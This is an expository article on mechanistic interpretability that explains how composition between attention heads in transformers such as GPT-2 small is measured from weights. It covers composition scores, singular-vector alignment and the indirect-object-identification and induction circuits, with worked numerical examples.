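# Composition between attention heads measured by the alignment of their singular directions

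## How attention heads read and write

Nearly all current language models are neural networks called transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. An early head can add a signal to a token's vector that changes where a head in a later layer attends or what it copies, a link that researchers call composition. Finding these links is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network runs.

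The most direct way to find which attention heads pass information to later ones is to run the model on a set of prompts, disturb one head and measure what changes downstream. The result may not hold for other prompts. The weights are the same for every prompt, so it would be useful if these links could be found from the weights alone. The usual approach is to compare the directions each head writes along with the directions later heads read along. If two of these directions are close, the heads are candidates for a link.

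### The residual stream and the matrices of a head

This geometry rests on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). That description centres on the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token) plus, in GPT-2, a learned vector for its position. Every head adds its output to the stream, as does every MLP layer, which passes the vector at each position separately through a hidden layer of nonlinear units. Later components take the running sum as input. The stream itself computes nothing, so an early head's output remains a term in the sum many layers later unless another component adds its negative.

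Most experiments on composition use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and it has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. "Head 8.6" means head 6 of layer 8, counting both from 0; some papers write L8H6 instead.

Each head works in only 64 dimensions. Three of its four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, have 64 rows and 768 columns, and they compress a residual vector into a query, a key and a value. The fourth, W_O, has 768 rows and 64 columns and expands the result back to full size. Write x_i for the residual vector at the token that is attending and x_j for the vector at a token it can attend to. The head then computes:

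```
query  q_i = W_Q x_i      key  k_j = W_K x_j      value  v_j = W_V x_j

attention logit    s_ij = q_i · k_j
attention weights  A_ij = softmax over j of (s_ij / √64)
output at i             = W_O (sum over j of A_ij v_j)
```

The softmax turns the logits for each i into positive weights that sum to 1. Substituting the first line into the others shows that the four matrices only ever act in pairs:

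```
s_ij        = x_i^T W_QK x_j               with  W_QK = W_Q^T W_K
output at i = sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j  with  W_OV = W_O W_V
```

The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves from there. Both are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, because everything passes through the head's 64 dimensions. Running a model with these large products would waste computation, but they are better for analysis than the separate weight matrices. The entries of W_V alone mean little, because one could multiply W_V by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and W_O by its inverse without changing the product W_OV or the head's behavior.

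GPT-2 also adds constant bias terms to its queries, keys and values. Elhage and colleagues leave these biases out of their equations. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) keeps the query and key biases by appending a 1 to every residual vector and enlarging the QK matrix to 769 by 769.

An earlier head's output can enter a later head by three routes. In Q-composition it changes the later head's queries, in K-composition its keys, and in V-composition its values. The first two alter the later head's attention pattern, while V-composition alters the content that the head carries. All three routes go through the same residual stream, where some overlap between heads is expected even by chance. A random 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, a twelfth of the squared length of any vector. Similarly, Franco and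 Crovella found from activations that most upstream heads write at least something into the query or key subspace of any given downstream head. A useful measure therefore has to separate the overlaps that the model uses from the rest.

### Read along one direction, write along another

The tool for taking a head apart into directions is the singular value decomposition. One can write any matrix W of rank r as a sum of r simple pieces,

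```
W = σ_0 u_0 v_0^T + σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + ... + σ_(r-1) u_(r-1) v_(r-1)^T
```

The left singular vectors u_k have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The same is true of the right singular vectors v_k. The singular values σ_k are positive and in descending order. When applied to a vector x, each piece takes the component of x along v_k, multiplies it by σ_k, and writes the result along u_k.

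Take a toy residual stream of three dimensions and a head whose OV matrix has rank 2:

```
    [ 0  0  3 ]      σ_0 = 5,  v_0 = (0, 0, 1),  u_0 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
W = [ 0  0  4 ]
    [ 2  0  0 ]      σ_1 = 2,  v_1 = (1, 0, 0),  u_1 = (0, 0, 1)
```

Let x = (1, 7, 2). The first piece reads 2 along v_0, scales it to 10 and writes (6, 8, 0). The second reads 1 along v_1, scales it to 2 and writes (0, 0, 2). Their sum is (6, 8, 2), which equals Wx. The 7 has no effect because v_0 and v_1 are both zero in that coordinate. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small works the same way with up to 64 pieces, so at least 704 of the 768 input dimensions have no effect on its output.

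Each piece is a component of the head. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) numbers the components from 0, from largest to smallest singular value, so 8.6.2 is the component of head 8.6 with the third-largest singular value.

With residual vectors as columns and matrices acting from the left, as above, the singular vectors have these roles:

| Matrix | Left singular vectors | Right singular vectors |
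|---|---|---|
| OV | write directions | value read directions |
| QK | query read directions | key read directions |

The QK matrix produces a single number, the attention logit, and writes nothing to the stream. Its singular value decomposition splits the logit into a sum of terms σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j). A term raises the logit strongly when the attending token has a large projection onto u_k and the attended token has a large projection of the same sign onto v_k. To look for Q-composition, one compares an earlier head's write directions with the left singular vectors of a later head's QK matrix. K-composition uses the right singular vectors of that QK matrix instead, and V-composition uses the right singular vectors of the later head's OV matrix.

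Papers differ on whether weight matrices multiply from the left or the right. The software library that Merullo and colleagues use multiplies from the right, so in their text a head writes along its right singular vectors. Papers that multiply from the left call these same directions left singular vectors.

### Cosine similarity and its sign

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Singular vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is just their dot product. Suppose a later head in the toy example has the read direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its cosine similarity with u_0 is 0.96, so the head reads the first component's signal at almost full strength. Its cosine similarity with u_1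 is 0, so the head reads nothing from the second component along this direction.

Two directions drawn at random in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity of typical size 1/√768, or about 0.036. A similarity of 0.3, which would be unremarkable in three dimensions, is about eight times that typical size.

The sign of a cosine with a single singular vector is arbitrary. Negating both u_k and v_k leaves the component u_k v_k^T unchanged, and which version a computer returns depends on the algorithm. A write direction with a cosine of −0.9 to a read direction is therefore as well aligned as one with a cosine of 0.9, so measures of alignment use the absolute value or the square. The sign becomes meaningful when one follows an input through the whole component, because flipping v_k changes the sign of the amount the head reads, flipping u_k reverses the direction it writes along, and the two changes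 cancel in the output.

Layer normalisation and rotary position encoding can both make the weight matrices alone an incomplete description of what a head reads. Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before each layer, subtracts the mean of the residual vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Rotary position encoding, which GPT-2 lacks but many newer models use, rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with token position, so position affects the logit through the distance between the two tokens.

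### A circuit with known links

A measure computed from weights needs test cases where the answer is already known by other means. For GPT-2 small, these come mostly from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its prompts were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean difference of 3.56. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names, and is not directly comparable to the 79.7% accuracy that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports for the same model on its own run of the task.

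Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, but in the input to one chosen receiver, they replaced a head's output with the output the same head gives when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the receiver depended on that head. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

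Two groups of heads detect that the second "John" is a repeat. Duplicate-token heads (mainly 0.1 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal about the first one's position. In the other group, previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "and". Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) at the second "John" then match that information through their keys, attend to "and", and also write a signal about the position of the first "John".

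S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), where S stands for the subject, John, act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John", read the repetition signal there through their values, and write it at "to". There it enters the queries of the name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), which attend to names in the sentence and copy them to the output. The signal lowers the name movers' attention to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead.

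| From | To | Input it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Keys |
| Duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Values |
| Induction heads | S-inhibition heads | Values |
| S-inhibition heads | Name-mover heads | Queries |

Three of the remaining heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) resemble duplicate-token or induction heads and act on the S-inhibition heads' keys. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) make the right answer less likely. Eight backup name movers take over the copying when the regular name movers are disabled.

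The S-inhibition heads mostly send the position of the name to avoid. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, some with the order of the names swapped and some with different names. The logit difference was close to 2.31 P + 0.99 T, where P is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is inverted. T is defined the same way for the identity of the name, and is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore has more than twice as much effect as the name itself. A signal this simple could plausibly fit into very few directions, so this link is a natural place to test comparisons of single singular vectors.

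### Why later work uses it as an answer key

The links in this circuit were found by intervening on a running model, so they are independent of the weight alignment they are used to test. They include all three kinds of composition. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit for comparison. Merullo and colleagues take links such as 3.0 to 7.9 (values) and 7.9 to 9.9 (queries) as given and test whether they appear in the weights. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, evaluate each measure by how highly it ranks heads that belong to the circuit.

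The circuit used as the answer key also has errors and gaps. It keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when every head outside it is knocked out. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets where the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. Knocking out all three name movers in the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup name movers compensated. The class labels are not quite settled either. Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed the scores for duplicate-token heads and replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5 in that class.

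Path patching also measures a slightly different connection from the one computed from the weights. Wang and colleagues counted a path as direct if it avoided other attention heads, even if it ran through MLP layers, whereas a product of two heads' matrices includes no MLP. They also patched into a whole class of receiving heads at once, such as the queries of all the name movers, so the evidence that head 8.10 acts on the name movers as a group is stronger than the evidence that it acts on head 9.6 in particular.

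The IOI circuit, which serves as the answer key, covers few of the possible links between heads in GPT-2 small. The model has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and with three kinds of composition that makes 28,512 possible links. Pairing every main head in the table above with every head it could send to gives only 32. The model learned to predict web text in general, so most of its heads presumably compose for purposes unrelated to identifying indirect objects. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that a measure may do badly on the IOI circuit because it picks up relations the circuit does not record. A high score for a pair outside the circuit could be a false alarm or a real link that nobody has studied yet.

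## 2021: The composition score and the induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues started with transformers small enough to write out in full. These had at most two layers, with attention heads but no MLP layers. Most had 12 heads per layer and 64 dimensions per head. A one-layer model of this kind mostly stores statistics about which token tends to follow the current one and which tokens become more likely if a particular token occurred earlier.

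Heads in a second layer can read what the first layer wrote to the residual stream. But each head uses only about a tenth to a hundredth of the stream's dimensions, so a second-layer head can easily read little or nothing of what a given first-layer head wrote. The problem was to measure how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head, and whether it does so through its queries, keys or values.

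### Multiplying out two layers

Take one head from each layer. Write OV1 for the first head's OV matrix and A1 for its attention weights, and QK2, OV2 and A2 for the second head's matrices and weights. Let x_i be the embedding at position i, and let y_i be the weighted average of the embeddings that the first head attends to from there. Leaving out biases, layer normalisation and the other heads, the residual stream after the first layer is

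```
x_i + OV1 y_i        with  y_i = sum over j of A1_ij x_j
```

The second head computes its attention logit from this sum on both sides. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

```
s_ij = (x_i + OV1 y_i)^T QK2 (x_j + OV1 y_j)

     =  x_i^T QK2 x_j                 embeddings only
     +  y_i^T (OV1^T QK2) x_j         Q-composition
     +  x_i^T (QK2 OV1) y_j           K-composition
     +  y_i^T (OV1^T QK2 OV1) y_j     both at once
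```

The matrix in the Q-composition term is the transpose of QK2^T OV1, so the two products to examine are W_QK^T W_OV for queries and W_QK W_OV for keys. The third product comes from the second head's output:

```
output at i = sum over j of A2_ij OV2 (x_j + OV1 y_j)

            = sum over j of A2_ij OV2 x_j
            + sum over j of A2_ij (OV2 OV1) y_j       V-composition
```

With 12 heads in the first layer, each side of the logit is a sum of 13 parts, so the full logit has 169 terms. One uses embeddings only, 12 are Q-composition, 12 are K-composition, and 144 combine a head on the query side with a head on the key side. A term with a large matrix does not necessarily determine where the head attends. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) makes this point about K-composition, where one still has to check that the term dominates the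 others.

### Virtual attention heads

V-composition has a property that the other two kinds lack. Substituting the definition of y_j into its term gives

```
sum over k of (A2 A1)_ik (OV2 OV1) x_k
```

This has the form of a single head's output, with attention pattern A2 A1 and OV matrix OV2 OV1. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information forward by two tokens. Q- and K-composition cannot be written as a single head like this.

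A model with two layers of 12 heads has 24 real heads and 144 virtual ones. In deeper models, the number of virtual heads made from two real heads grows with the square of the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues speculated that large models might use virtual heads for tasks too small to need a whole real head, such as carrying the tense of a passage.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that virtual heads mattered little in its two-layer model. The test held the attention patterns fixed at their values from a normal run and measured the loss with only the direct path from embedding to output, then with paths through one head added, and then with paths through two. Adding the two-head paths, which are the virtual heads, improved the loss only slightly. Because the test removed all the virtual heads together, it would also have caught many small contributions that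 added up.

### The composition score

The composition score measures how large each of the three products is, relative to the matrices that go into it:

```
Q-composition    ‖QK2^T OV1‖ / (‖QK2‖ ‖OV1‖)
K-composition    ‖QK2 OV1‖   / (‖QK2‖ ‖OV1‖)
V-composition    ‖OV2 OV1‖   / (‖OV2‖ ‖OV1‖)
```

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the two norms keeps a head's scores unchanged when all its weights are doubled.

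The score cannot be negative because norms are never negative. It also cannot exceed 1. Each entry of a product MW is the dot product of a row of M and a column of W, and the square of a dot product is at most the product of the two squared lengths. Summing over all rows and columns gives ‖MW‖² ≤ ‖M‖² ‖W‖². The score is 0 when everything the first head writes is perpendicular to everything the second head reads. It is 1 only if all the rows of M and all the columns of W lie along one line, so that both heads use a single shared direction.

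The toy OV matrix from the previous section wrote along (0.6, 0.8, 0) with strength 5 and along (0, 0, 1) with strength 2. Its Frobenius norm is √29, or about 5.39. Suppose a later head reads its keys along only one direction:

| Key read direction | Calculation | K-composition score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 4.8 / 5.39 | 0.89 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 / 5.39 | 0.37 |
| (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 / 5.39 | 0 |

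The second read direction matches one of the write directions exactly, but the score is only 0.37 because the first head writes weakly along that direction.

Real heads use many directions, which lowers their scores. If one head wrote along 64 directions with equal strength, and another read with equal strength from 64 directions spanning the same subspace, the score would be 8/64, or 0.125. Unrelated heads still score above 0. When one matrix is randomly oriented, the score in a 768-dimensional stream is about 0.036, the typical cosine similarity of two random directions. Elhage and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. A corrected score of 0 means that two heads overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative score means that they overlap less.

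### Induction on a repeated sequence

The two-layer model used composition mainly in a circuit that continues repeated text. If the sequence "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is A, the circuit predicts B. It needs a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second, a pairing that also appears in the IOI circuit.

Take the sequence START A B C A, where START is a special token that opens every text. The previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about the token it finds there. At the final A, the induction head forms a query from the embedding of A. Through K-composition, it compares this query with the information that the previous-token head left at each position:

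| Position | Token | Information added by the previous-token head | Match with the query for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | START | START | no |
| 1 | A | START | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

For this to work, the matrix QK2 OV1 has to give a large number when the two tokens are the same and a small one when they differ. Suppose a match adds 5 to the scaled logit and everything else adds 0. The softmax then puts 97% of the attention on position 2. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token at that position, which raises the output logit of B.

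The induction heads depend on the previous-token head in the first layer. A head that compared the query with the tokens directly could find the earlier A, but it would copy A. The previous-token head shifts the keys by one position, so the query matches the token after the earlier A, which is the one to copy. When no earlier copy exists, the induction heads attend to the first token and do almost nothing. They also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

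Q-composition can produce the same result. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a first-layer duplicate-token head that, at the final A, attends to the earlier A and writes that token's position. The second-layer head uses this position in its query to attend to the next token. This only works if the residual stream contains position embeddings. GPT-2's does, but the models of Elhage and colleagues added position embeddings only when computing queries and keys.

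### What the scores showed in the two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues first reported that only K-composition stood out, and only between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were the induction heads. Most other heads seemed to take no part in composition.

The diagram behind this result contained a mistake, which the researchers later corrected. To save computation, their software had moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This leaves a product's trace and nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change its Frobenius norm, as a small example shows:

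```
P = [ 0  1 ]    Q = [ 1  0 ]    PQ = [ 0  0 ]    QP = [ 0  1 ]
    [ 0  0 ]        [ 0  0 ]         [ 0  0 ]         [ 0  0 ]
```

Both products have trace 0, but the norm of PQ is 0 and the norm of QP is 1. For K-composition, the software had computed a norm such as ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T‖, where W_K and W_Q belong to the later head and W_O and W_V to the earlier one. This norm is large only if the earlier head writes where the later head reads its keys and also reads where the later head reads its queries. An induction pair meets both conditions because the previous-token head must carry the same token information that the query has to match. The mistaken measure was therefore unusually good at finding induction circuits but poor at finding anything else.

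The corrected diagram still had the link from the previous-token head, but it showed more composition overall. The main addition was that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits Elhage and colleagues' earlier observation that some induction heads match more than one preceding token.

The score alone cannot show that these heads perform induction. Reversing the sign of OV1 leaves every score unchanged, but would make the heads attend less to matching tokens instead of more. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked at the eigenvalues of the K-composition term, written as a matrix from tokens to tokens. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises the attention paid to that same combination. The eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for the induction heads, as were those of the matrices through which these heads affect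 the output. A high composition score implies neither result, so the eigenvalues are separate evidence for the proposed algorithm.

### The score in other models

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, compared the score with direct interventions. Their model was also a two-layer, attention-only transformer, with a 64-dimensional residual stream and eight heads per layer. Each input showed two labeled handwritten characters and then a third from one of the same two classes, and the model had to give the third character's label. The trained model solved this induction problem with 99.99% accuracy.

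The researchers used attention patterns to identify first-layer heads 1, 2 and 5 as previous-token heads. To separate the effects of V-composition from those of Q- and K-composition, they removed first-layer heads while restoring either the second layer's attention patterns or its values from a normal run. Restoring the patterns leaves only V-composition disrupted, while restoring the values leaves only Q- and K-composition disrupted.

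| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads mainly affected where the second layer attended, and the other five mainly affected what it copied. So V-composition was important in this model, although it had been minor in the model of Elhage and colleagues.

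Singh and colleagues next kept only one head active in each layer, which shows what each pair can do alone. First-layer head 1 could drive second-layer head 3, head 2 could drive heads 1, 2 and 3, and head 5 could drive heads 1 and 3. The path from head 2 to head 3 reached 90% accuracy with the values restored. The composition scores showed the strongest links, which were K-composition from head 2 to heads 1 and 3 and V-composition from head 6 to head 3. But Singh and colleagues judged the scores "way noisier" than the interventions and much harder to interpret.

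They judged this from plots, without measuring an error rate, and their score differs from the 2021 version. They multiplied W_O by W_K or W_V alone instead of using the full OV and QK matrices. Rescaling the rows of W_K and compensating in W_Q would change this score without changing the model's behavior. Their model was also narrow, with a chance score of about 0.125 in 64 dimensions, compared with 0.036 in GPT-2 small. The noise they saw may therefore be worse than the original score would give in a wider model.

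Researchers have also used the score to follow heads whose roles they already know. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition through the training of a small language model. In the later stages, the scores fell between the future induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads.

The dependence of induction on previous-token heads also appears in somewhat larger models, though the evidence is uneven. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports what happened when the researchers removed eight or nine previous-token heads from three models and tested them on artificial repeated sequences:

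| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads removed | Same number of random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The baseline accuracies are so low that they could not fall much further, and in OLMoE removing random heads caused most of the same drop. The Pythia result is the clearest of the three. None of the three results depends on composition scores, so they support the induction circuit but don't test the composition score itself.

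*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) tested the score directly in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and had to produce the target. The researchers picked out the heads that attend from the final position to the target, as an induction head should. These heads had stronger K-composition with previous-token heads in earlier layers than other heads in the same layers did. Every p-value was at most 0.0083 in a one-sided Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another.

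This is better evidence for the score than a few examples from a two-layer model, because the researchers chose the heads by their attention, without using the score. But a small p-value is a poor measure of how far apart the two groups are, and the test does not identify which previous-token head feeds which induction head.

### Why groups separate when single pairs do not

The Pythia result is compatible with the noise that Singh and colleagues saw. Suppose a model has 1,000 pairs of heads, of which 20 have a real link. Scores in each group are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and linked pairs score one standard deviation higher on average. A randomly chosen linked pair then outscores a randomly chosen unlinked pair only 76% of the time, but a Mann–Whitney test would typically give a p-value below 0.001.

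A search for links that uses the same scores and keeps every pair more than 2 units above the unlinked average returns about 22 unlinked pairs and only 3 of the 20 linked ones. About seven of every eight candidates are therefore false. The test averages over many pairs, so random variation largely cancels, but a search relies on each score individually. The share of false candidates is higher when real links are rarer, and they may be very rare in a model with thousands of pairs.

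The whole-matrix score is also insensitive to links that use few directions. In the earlier example, two heads each use 64 directions with equal strength in a 768-dimensional stream, and the score is about 0.036 if their orientations are random. If one write direction matches one read direction perfectly and the rest remain random, the later head could read a signal along that direction at full strength, but the score rises only to about 0.039.

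## 2022: The score rewritten as angles between singular vectors

The composition score reduces the product of two matrices to one number. In 2022, researchers rewrote the product in terms of singular vectors, which keeps every pair of directions separate. The algebra is short and explains most of what affects the score.

### The interaction matrix

Call the earlier head the writer and the later head the reader. Let W be the writer's OV matrix. Let M be the reader's matrix: W_QK^T for Q-composition, W_QK for K-composition and W_OV for V-composition. With this choice, the reader's read directions are always the right singular vectors of M. The two decompositions are

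```
W = sum over j of σ_j u_j v_j^T      u_j: write directions
M = sum over i of τ_i p_i r_i^T      r_i: read directions
```

Multiplying M by W places every r_i next to every u_j, and their dot product is the cosine of the angle θ_ij between them:

```
M W  = sum over i and j of C_ij p_i v_j^T

C_ij = τ_i σ_j cos θ_ij
```

The numbers C_ij form the interaction matrix. An entry is large only if the writer writes strongly along u_j, the reader reads strongly along r_i, and the two directions are close. If the writer's input has a component of 1 along v_j, then C_ij is the amount that reaches the reader's side along p_i. In GPT-2 small, the interaction matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, whereas the full product has 589,824.

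The matrices p_i v_j^T all have Frobenius norm 1, and they are perpendicular to one another if one treats each as a long vector. The squared norm of the product is therefore the sum of the squared entries of C. Dividing by the squared norms of M and W gives

```
score² = sum over i and j of a_i b_j cos² θ_ij

a_i = τ_i² / (sum of all τ²)      b_j = σ_j² / (sum of all σ²)
```

The weights a_i b_j sum to 1, so the squared composition score is a weighted average of squared cosines. The toy writer from the earlier sections has singular values 5 and 2, so its weights are 25/29 and 4/29. A reader with the single direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) has cosines of 0.96 and 0 with the two write directions. The squared score is therefore 25/29 × 0.96², or about 0.79, and its square root is the 0.89 found earlier.

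Yamagiwa and colleagues derive the same identity but object to its weights because a few strong directions can dominate the average. A direction with a tenth of the largest singular value gets a hundredth of the largest weight. The cosine between two such directions, one in each head, gets one ten-thousandth of the weight given to the cosine between the two strongest directions.

This matters because small singular values seem to be more than noise left over from training. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained transformers' weight matrices with those expected from random matrices, and finds clear differences among the smallest values as well as the largest. Where these differences occur, the singular vectors also overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the model's activations. A link between heads that runs through one of these directions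 with a small singular value would barely affect the composition score.

The identity also implies that the size of a matrix cannot lower the score by itself, because doubling a matrix changes neither its weights a_i nor any cosine. In GPT-2 small, the Frobenius norm of the QK matrices is largest in the first layer and falls with depth, while that of the OV matrices rises. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that V-composition scores tend to be lower where the denominator is larger, with a rank correlation of −0.386, and they suggest that large denominators hold the scores down. Since size alone has no effect, the directions or the relative sizes of the singular values must change along with it.

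### Two heads that share a plane

Suppose that a writer and a reader use the same two-dimensional plane, and that each has singular values 3 and 1. Everything the writer writes lies where the reader can read it. The score still depends on which directions meet. In an aligned pair, the reader reads most strongly along the direction in which the writer writes most strongly. In a crossed pair, it reads most strongly along the writer's weak direction:

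```
aligned  C = [ 9  0 ]      crossed  C = [ 0  3 ]
             [ 0  1 ]                   [ 3  0 ]
```

Each head has a squared norm of 9 + 1 = 10, and its weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The scores are

```
aligned  √(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = √0.82 = 0.91
crossed  √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = √0.18 = 0.42
```

The crossed pair scores less than half as high as the aligned pair, although the shared plane is the same in both. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is the average squared length of its output when its inputs vary equally in all directions. For such inputs, the aligned pair transmits a stronger signal, with an average squared length of 82 compared with 18 for the crossed pair.

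Vectors in a real residual stream vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the writer's inputs vary only along the direction that feeds its weak write direction. For an input of 1, the aligned pair now passes on 1 × 1 = 1, and the crossed pair passes on 1 × 3 = 3. The crossed pair passes on more even though its composition score is lower. We can't tell from the weights alone which case applies.

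### From axioms to a tighter denominator

One can also start from what a measure of composition ought to do, and then look for a formula. A proposal from 2022 set three conditions for a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

- The measure equals 1 exactly when the reader responds to every nonzero signal that the writer can write.
- It equals 0 exactly when the reader ignores everything that the writer can write.
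- Between these extremes, it rises smoothly as the overlap grows.

Counting dimensions nearly satisfies all three. The result is 1 minus the fraction of the writer's dimensions that the reader ignores. If a writer can write in 64 dimensions and the reader ignores 16 of them, the result is 0.75. It increases with the overlap, but in steps.

It fails on trained heads because a direction has no effect on a reader only if it is exactly perpendicular to all of the reader's read directions, and training with finite-precision numbers almost never produces an exact right angle. Training also leaves hardly any singular values at exactly zero. Yamagiwa and colleagues estimated the ranks of the attention weight matrices in GPT-2 small and found reasonable support for treating them all as full rank, meaning a rank of 64.

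A writer in GPT-2 small can then write in 64 dimensions, and a reader ignores a subspace of 704. These add up to 768, so two such subspaces share no direction unless they are specially placed. The count is therefore 1 for practically every pair of heads, including pairs with random weights. In three dimensions, a writer along (1, 0, 0) and a reader along (0.001, 1, 0) would also get a 1, although their cosine is only 0.001. The determinant of the product, another natural candidate, is always 0 because the product is a 768-by-768 matrix with rank at most 64.

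The Frobenius norm avoids both problems because it responds to the size of each cosine. Its remaining weakness is the denominator. The aligned pair could not match any better, yet it scores 0.91 and not 1. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a smaller denominator that pairs the singular values in order, largest with largest:

```
tighter score = ‖M W‖ / √(sum over k of τ_k² σ_k²)
```

This score cannot exceed 1 either. The squared cosines between one read direction and all the write directions sum to at most 1, and so do those between one write direction and all the read directions. Within these limits, the sum of the squared entries of C is largest when the strongest read direction coincides with the strongest write direction, the second-strongest with the second-strongest, and so on. If the singular values in each head are all positive and different, only this arrangement reaches 1.

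In the example, the new denominator is √(81 + 1) = √82 instead of 10. The table adds a pair in which the reader's two directions lie at 45 degrees to the writer's, so all four squared cosines are 0.5.

| Arrangement in the shared plane | Composition score | Tighter score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.91 | 1 |
| At 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Crossed | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The difference is larger for heads that use many directions. Two heads that read and write the same 64 dimensions with equal strength have a composition score of 0.125, but their tighter score is 1. The tighter score takes little extra computation, because computing the norm of the product efficiently already uses both decompositions.

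The tighter score still assumes that heads compose best when they rank their directions in the same order. It reaches 1 only if they do, or if at least one head has equal singular values where the orders differ. The model's task may require a later head to amplify a faint signal from an earlier one, as in the crossed pair, but that pair scores 0.47.

### Equal singular values

Singular vectors are not always unique. Suppose a writer's OV matrix has two equal singular values. Rotating the two corresponding write directions within their plane, and the matching input directions by the same angle, leaves the matrix unchanged, so a computer returns one of infinitely many valid pairs.

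If a writer has equal strength along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a reader has the single read direction (1, 0, 0), the cosines are 1 and 0, which looks like a perfect match with one write direction. Because the two strengths are equal, the write directions can be rotated by 45 degrees in their plane without changing the model. The cosines then become 0.71 and 0.71 up to sign, which looks like two partial matches.

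The squared cosines sum to 1 in both cases. More generally, if all the reader's singular values in a block of the interaction matrix are equal, and all the writer's are equal, the choice of singular vectors changes the block's entries but not the sum of their squares. The composition score adds up these sums, so the choice doesn't affect it. But the choice can change the result of a method that looks for the largest single cosine. Singular values that are close but not equal cause a similar problem, because a small change in the weights can mix their vectors.

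### How much alignment chance produces

A cosine is evidence of a link only if it is larger than unrelated directions would give. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.036, the square root of 1/768. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector sum to 1 and all have the same average, so its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/768.

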